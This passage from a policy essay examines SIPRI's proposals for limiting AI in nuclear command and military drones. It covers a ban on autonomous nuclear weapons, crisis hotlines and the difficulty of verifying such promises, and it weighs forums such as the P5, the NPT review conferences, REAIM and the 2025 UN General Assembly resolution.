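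An AI version of an incidents-at-sea agreement might set safe distances for underwater drones, especially near submarines that carry nuclear missiles. States could build on the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, a voluntary 2014 agreement that China, France, Russia and the United States have joined. Wan reports that Norway and Russia extended their incidents-at-sea agreement to deep-sea remotely operated vehicles in 2021, which is some evidence that existing rules can cover new technology. That was before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and Wan describes the wider set of crisis agreements with Russia as frayed.

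The naval model suits drones better than software. As examples of provocative activity, Su and colleagues mention an Australian, British and American test of algorithms that process sonar data to track Chinese submarines, and a Chinese satellite, apparently with AI on board, that photographed an American naval base in Virginia. A captain can see a destroyer that comes too close and complain about it, but a submarine crew can't tell when an algorithm in another country is analysing recordings of its engine noise.

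Su and colleagues also want states to ensure that drones never carry nuclear weapons and never attack nuclear infrastructure. The second part would be hard for a country at war to accept. In June 2025 Ukraine sent 117 drones against Russian airfields and disabled an estimated 10 to 13 nuclear-capable bombers. According to Wan, Ukraine was apparently targeting the aircraft that had been launching cruise missiles in the war. A rule protecting those bombers because of their nuclear role would have applied even while they were being used to bomb Ukraine.

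### The proposed ban on autonomous nuclear weapons

SIPRI's most ambitious proposed limit is an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems. Su and colleagues give it as an example of a "concrete and easily achievable goal". No such system is thought to be in service, but they consider one a foreseeable risk to all sides and want states to act early, because technology often develops faster than the rules for it. However, they also assume that blanket prohibitions on capabilities are unlikely, and say this ban might have to cover all dual-capable platforms (vehicles and launchers that can carry either conventional or nuclear weapons).

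The ban's feasibility depends on how it defines "autonomous". Ballistic missiles fly without a pilot and cruise missiles steer themselves to their targets, so a ban on all self-guided nuclear weapons would abolish most of the world's arsenals. A narrow ban could instead forbid machines to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon without a human order. Most nuclear-armed states could probably accept that, but it would add little to their existing promise of human control. An intermediate ban would cover uncrewed vehicles that carry nuclear weapons and can patrol or choose a route by themselves for long periods. It would impose a real restriction, affecting Russia first.

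Poseidon is a nuclear-armed underwater drone that President Vladimir Putin presented in 2018. In June 2025 Chernavskikh and Palayer wrote that it would reportedly operate autonomously once deployed. Putin announced a successful test in late October 2025, but there is no firm public evidence that it has been deployed since then. If a human must order each launch and choose the target, Russia could argue that Poseidon complies with the narrow ban. The intermediate ban would require Russia to abandon a weapon it has spent years developing, and Su and colleagues do not suggest what Russia might get in return.

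Extending the ban to dual-capable platforms would prevent a state from building an autonomous bomber, describing it as conventional and loading nuclear bombs in a crisis. But it would also prohibit building the bomber for conventional war, and militaries that expect to depend on uncrewed aircraft are unlikely to agree to that. A ban that would change states' forces is therefore hard to achieve. States might sign a narrower ban soon, but it would be easy to evade or close to what they have already promised.

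### Hotlines, notifications and declarations

SIPRI's proposals for communication would require less of states. Moscow and Washington set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and agreed on a separate link for cyber incidents in 2013. Su and colleagues suggest similar lines for military operations that involve AI, and think these could be particularly relevant to India and Pakistan. If a drone strayed towards a nuclear base because its navigation had failed, its owner could explain the fault before the other side assumed the approach was deliberate.

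The May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan shows what a hotline could and could not do. India attacked with BrahMos supersonic cruise missiles that reportedly used AI for guidance and target recognition, and one strike hit Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. Pakistan reportedly had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether a missile was nuclear. BrahMos flies at nearly a kilometre per second, so that time presumably covered roughly the last 30 to 45 kilometres of its flight.

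A call could not have settled the matter in that time. An Indian officer would have had to place it, and a Pakistani officer would have had to answer, believe the message and pass it to someone with authority. Believing the message would have been the hardest part, because a country that had launched a nuclear weapon would also have every reason to claim that the warhead was conventional. India could have called earlier, but a warning specific enough to be useful would have helped Pakistan shoot down the missile or move its aircraft.

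A hotline would be more useful before or after the strike than during it. In peacetime or early in a crisis, the two governments could have agreed to keep missiles away from nuclear command centres, or discussed how Pakistan would interpret an attack near one. After the strike, India could have explained what it had aimed at and whether it planned to strike again. The two armies had a hotline, and according to the Indian government, senior officers used it on 10 May to arrange the ceasefire. But a hotline only helps if the two sides use it. When India accidentally fired a BrahMos missile into Pakistan in March 2022, it took two days to acknowledge the mistake publicly.

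China and the United States have since taken up part of the idea. In September 2026 they agreed to establish what both governments called "a bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026) and to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). The governments' sentence on the AI channel doesn't define an incident or mention nuclear weapons. Unless the two sides agree in advance what the channel covers, officials may hesitate over whether to report a strange radar reading or a lost drone through it, through a military line or through neither.

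Chernavskikh and Palayer also recommend notifications, in which a state would announce, for example, an exercise with autonomous vehicles before a rival's sensors detected it. Joint data centres, a longer-term proposal from March 2025, might let officers from several countries compare information about an AI incident. Each nuclear-armed state could also publicly declare how it plans to use AI in its nuclear forces. Rivals would then be less tempted to assume the worst, provided that the declaration contained more than another general promise.

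### Promises that outsiders cannot check

Arms control has usually dealt with objects that states can count through inspections and satellite images. A missile launcher looks the same from above whether or not it runs AI. Su and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to verify that a military has used AI at all, and perhaps harder to determine how much it influenced a system's behaviour or what the humans involved did. An inspector would need the software, the records of its use and the operators' procedures, and an enemy could use the same material to learn how to deceive the system. Su and colleagues call such access practically impossible, even between states that cooperate. The findings of a full inspection would also be out of date after the next software update.

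Su and colleagues therefore rely on confidence-building measures and political commitments, which they hope will become habits and eventually formal agreements. One model is the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, which the United States launched in 2014 and in which 30 countries and the European Union look for ways to build confidence without exposing secrets. The plan is circular, as they partly acknowledge. States need trust before they will discuss protocols for sensitive systems. Verification could help create that trust, but it requires access that distrustful states refuse.

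A sceptic would object that a commitment does not constrain governments if nobody can verify it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret biological weapons programme after joining it. A government that believed AI would give it a decisive advantage might do the same.

States have also largely kept some promises that nobody verified. In 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union each announced that they would withdraw thousands of tactical nuclear weapons, and they carried out most of the withdrawals without inspections, because both governments wanted to be rid of the weapons. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, says that norms like those behind the nuclear taboo can also stigmatize unethical uses of AI. A public commitment gives officials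 something to cite when a contractor or commander wants to cut corners.

This reply is convincing for much of SIPRI's list because many of the measures serve a state's own interests. No government wants its own warning system to raise a false alarm, so testing, operator training and fail-safe reviews are worth having even if every rival cheats. Hotlines are partly self-verifying, since each side can tell whether the other answers. The reply is much weaker for limits that require a state to give something up. A navy that secretly kept using AI to track submarines would gain an advantage over one that had stopped, and the one that had stopped would probably never find out.

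## The forums where states could agree on these measures

No international forum deals specifically with AI in nuclear weapons. In March 2025 Su and colleagues wrote that creating one "could be a valuable step forwards", because it might connect separate talks on military AI, nuclear weapons and other new technologies. By October Su and colleagues had concluded that a dedicated forum was "not realistic", because relations between nuclear-armed states were too poor and some were much further ahead with military AI than others. The two papers don't strictly contradict each other, but the practical advice changed from creating a new forum to using existing ones. Wan, who worked on both papers, leaves the idea open in his chapter of the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026), where he recommends finding out whether new platforms would have enough political support.

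SIPRI proposes starting with existing informal forums, such as the REAIM summits and Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament (CEND), a discussion series that the United States launched. Officials could try out ideas there without committing their governments. The P5, the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognizes, or a UN group would later turn the most promising ideas into formal understandings. The UN group could be a small panel of government experts or a working group open to every member state. Su and colleagues also suggest a UN study of which risks worry states most and a Security Council declaration supporting national pledges, though any of the P5 could veto the declaration.

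| Forum | Nuclear-armed participants | What it can produce | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral talks | Any two | Hotlines, joint statements, agreements | Other states remain free to do as they like |
| P5 process | China, France, Russia, United Kingdom, United States | Joint statements, common practices | Little progress since 2022; four nuclear-armed states excluded |
| NPT review conferences | The same five | A consensus document, national reports | No consensus since 2010 |
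| REAIM summits | Varies by summit | Non-binding texts | China and the United States did not endorse the latest one |
| CEND | States inside and outside the NPT | Frank discussion | Consensus unlikely |
| UN General Assembly | All nine | Non-binding resolutions, studies, expert groups | Nuclear-armed states can ignore the majority |

Bilateral talks have produced the most concrete results so far. China and the United States issued the Biden–Xi statement in 2024, and in September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, which resembles the hotlines SIPRI had recommended. Neither step needed a third country's consent. But these agreements don't cover India and Pakistan, which have far less time to interpret each other's missile launches.

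### The five recognized nuclear powers

The United States raised AI in nuclear command in the P5 process, the consultations among the five recognized nuclear-weapon states, and sought a joint commitment to human control. Paul Dean, an American arms control official, told journalists in 2024 that such a pledge would be "very welcome in a P5 context", according to *U.S. Wants China to Pledge It Won’t Let AI Control Nuclear Weapons*. Su and colleagues write that Russia was reportedly reluctant to engage, but their source is an American statement, so this is one side's account. The P5 process had in any case made little progress since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

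As the Arms Control Association notes, all five governments have affirmed human control in some form. Separate statements let each government choose its own words, but a joint pledge would require the five to choose between the broad 2022 wording, which covers the information behind a decision, and the narrow wording that China accepted in 2024. In July 2026 the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) was still urging them to develop a common agenda on the subject. The declaration that Trump, Xi and Putin issued in November apparently left AI out.

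Experts from the five countries have had more success than their governments. Between 2022 and 2024 they took part in an unofficial dialogue, which led to the Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain*. It proposes joint political declarations by the P5, regular meetings of technical officials and a meeting of senior leaders at least every two years. Su and colleagues think informal dialogues like this one may have to come before official talks. These dialogues keep people in contact and produce draft language, but the participants can't make commitments for their governments.

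Even willing governments might hesitate to accept limits that apply only to the P5. Su and colleagues expect the P5 to worry about putting themselves at a disadvantage against India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan, which are outside the NPT. For example, the P5 might agree not to use AI to hunt for one another's mobile missile launchers, but software that can find a Chinese launcher can probably find a North Korean one too. The United States would then have to give up a tool it wants against North Korea, which would have promised nothing in return, or keep the tool and ask China to trust that it was not being used to find Chinese launchers. This is a serious argument against limits on capabilities, but a weak one against a joint pledge on human control. A government loses little military advantage by promising that a person will decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and India and Pakistan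 have already made promises of their own.

NPT review conferences bring together the same five states and the treaty's non-nuclear members. The 2026 conference, which closed on 22 May, was the third in a row to end without a final document, according to SIPRI. Some countries had raised AI during the preparations, and Su and colleagues had warned that the subject was becoming entangled in older nuclear disputes. However, Russia and the United States did state their positions on human control in their national reports to the conference, which partly fulfils SIPRI's recommendation for national declarations on AI. Wan would like a subsidiary body of the NPT review process to assess new technologies systematically, but the treaty's members would first have to agree to create it.

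### Informal forums as incubators

REAIM held its third summit, the first since SIPRI's October report, in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the outcome at the summit, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. Waldersee (2026), in a Reuters report with the same title, wrote that tensions between the United States and its European allies had made some governments hesitate. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45 endorsers, compared with more than 60 for the previous summit's text. France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom are the only nuclear-armed states among the 45. The United States had endorsed the texts of the first two summits and China had endorsed the first, but neither endorsed this one.

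The outcome document, *Pathways to Action* by REAIM (2026), never mentions nuclear weapons, so it omits the 2024 Blueprint's sentence on human control. REAIM's own expert commission had recommended going further, with a legally binding agreement to keep humans in control of nuclear use. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a school of international studies in Singapore, finds the omission unsurprising because nuclear-armed states don't want conditions on their arsenals. That reluctance explains the lack of a binding agreement better than it explains the loss of the milder sentence, which France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom had accepted in 2024. The drafters may have dropped the sentence to win over China and the United States, but neither country endorsed the document.

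Some of what remains matches SIPRI's list. The document calls for thorough testing, training for operators and protection against data poisoning, including by terrorists. It also encourages states to share their national policies, hold table-top exercises and consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis. These confidence-building measures are voluntary, and the document applies none of them specifically to nuclear command. The summit ended without any indication of whether there would be a fourth.

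CEND has a more suitable membership, with officials from more than 40 states, including nuclear-armed states inside and outside the NPT. Su and colleagues don't expect them to reach a consensus, but think the informal setting could let them talk frankly about how a crisis might escalate. That informality also makes CEND hard to evaluate, because useful conversations there may leave no public record.

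### The General Assembly's resolution

The United Nations acted sooner than SIPRI's sequence suggests. On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which deals specifically with AI in nuclear command. The Assembly demanded that humans keep control and oversight of NC3 systems until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. It urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that affirm this control and put it into practice, and it called for confidence-building measures. It also put the subject on its agenda for 2026.

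Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico submitted the draft to the UN General Assembly in October. Its contents are close to what SIPRI recommends, but SIPRI's report came out the same month, so it probably did not inspire the draft.

The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and no nuclear-armed state voted for it. According to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it, as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

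France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against a principle they had championed since 2022. According to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, they objected that the text did not reflect AI's potential benefits for nuclear command, and China's reasoning was similar. The resolution does mention benefits, but only for disarmament and reducing risk. Pakistan complained that it left out dangers beyond nuclear command, which are also one of SIPRI's main concerns, and that it overlooked differences in how states run their command systems and what they disclose. Russia considered it premature for the Assembly to discuss the matter before the nuclear-armed states had done so among themselves, but its own reported reluctance to discuss it in the P5 weakens that argument.

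A more balanced text might win over France and the United Kingdom, but the United States may be harder to persuade because it has objected to the forum as much as to the wording. In 2024 it voted for a general resolution on military AI, but in 2025 it voted against a similar one, which passed by 167 votes to 5. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reported that the American delegation feared a "global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over AI.

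### Whether human control makes nuclear weapons more acceptable

Su and colleagues report that, in closed meetings, officials from some countries without nuclear weapons have worried that requiring humans to decide on nuclear use could legitimize those decisions. Some of these countries also see talk of risk reduction as a way to normalize the possession of nuclear weapons and put off disarmament. The International Committee of the Red Cross considers it extremely doubtful that anyone could use nuclear weapons in accordance with humanitarian law, which implies that a nuclear strike would almost certainly be illegal even under perfect human control.

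The best reply is that requiring human control over nuclear weapons does not permit their use, just as a law that forbids computers to pass death sentences does not endorse the death penalty. Zimbabwe (2025) made this argument when it explained its vote for the resolution, which it supported "not as a license" to use nuclear weapons or threaten anyone with them, but to insist that humans stay in control until states have eliminated them. The resolution also affirms that reducing risk is no substitute for disarmament. Many opponents of nuclear weapons seem to accept this reasoning. Austria and Mexico, two of the resolution's sponsors, are leading supporters of the treaty that bans nuclear weapons. A separate resolution in support of that treaty received 119 votes on the same day, one more than the resolution on AI.

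The worry that risk reduction will delay disarmament is harder to answer, because it depends on how governments behave after they sign. The European Leadership Network commentary defends risk reduction as an immediate way to lower the danger while disarmament talks are blocked. But most nuclear-armed states are modernizing or expanding their arsenals, and a government could easily cite its AI safeguards when asked why it has not disarmed. Non-nuclear states have good reason to keep demanding disarmament and, until then, safeguards on early-warning software, since a nuclear war that began with a false alarm would harm them too.

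### How slowly formal talks move

The talks on autonomous weapons give some idea of how long a formal agreement might take. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to start developing rules. Experts have two years to draft a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. A day before the decision, Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) described Russia as holding up the talks.

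In *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, Deen (2026) reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had urged the delegates to move towards negotiating a binding instrument. The decision sets a task and a deadline, so "dead end" is too harsh. Even so, 15 years will have passed by the time the experts are due to finish, and governments would still have to adopt the result. SIPRI can't simply add nuclear weapons to these talks, because the convention limits their scope. Separate nuclear talks would involve even more secrecy, and several of the same governments could obstruct them.

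Formal agreement can also come quickly when the main powers want it. The Soviet Union and the United States signed their hotline agreement about eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. The crisis had badly frightened both governments, and they didn't need any other country's consent.

### Testing SIPRI's sequence

The first half of SIPRI's sequence, in which an informal forum passes its ideas to a formal one, has worked for military AI in general. This process began before SIPRI recommended it in 2025. The General Assembly took up the subject only in 2024, after groups outside the UN had discussed it, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The Netherlands and South Korea, which co-chair the informal forum REAIM, sponsored the Assembly's resolutions on military AI.

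Six non-nuclear states brought AI in nuclear command to the General Assembly without any agreement among the P5. Two months later REAIM, where such proposals were supposed to develop first, dropped nuclear weapons from its text. RSIS is fairly optimistic about the resolution and thinks states can use it to develop norms gradually. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*, from the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, puts more weight on the rivalry and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states that limit the resolution. The votes support the more cautious view. Moving a proposal to a more formal forum does not help much if the governments that would have to apply it refuse to support it.

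The European Leadership Network commentary proposes a different order of steps. Nuclear-armed states would begin with fail-safe reviews at home and crisis protocols with individual rivals, while the P5 worked on how to communicate about incidents and how to treat AI-generated assessments in warning systems. In Europe, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) could adapt its existing rules on notifying military exercises to cover those that involve AI, without requiring states to disclose nuclear secrets. In July 2026, a gathering of Nobel laureates and others in Rome called for a treaty against the reckless use of AI in nuclear command. The commentary takes this call seriously but expects negotiations to take time.

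This order fits the events of 2026 better than SIPRI's, since China and the United States agreed on an AI channel in a year when REAIM lost support and the NPT conference failed. SIPRI recommends most of the same measures, so the disagreement is mainly about where to start. But starting with national reviews and bilateral deals would give countries without nuclear weapons little say in the early rules, even though those countries put the subject on the UN's agenda.
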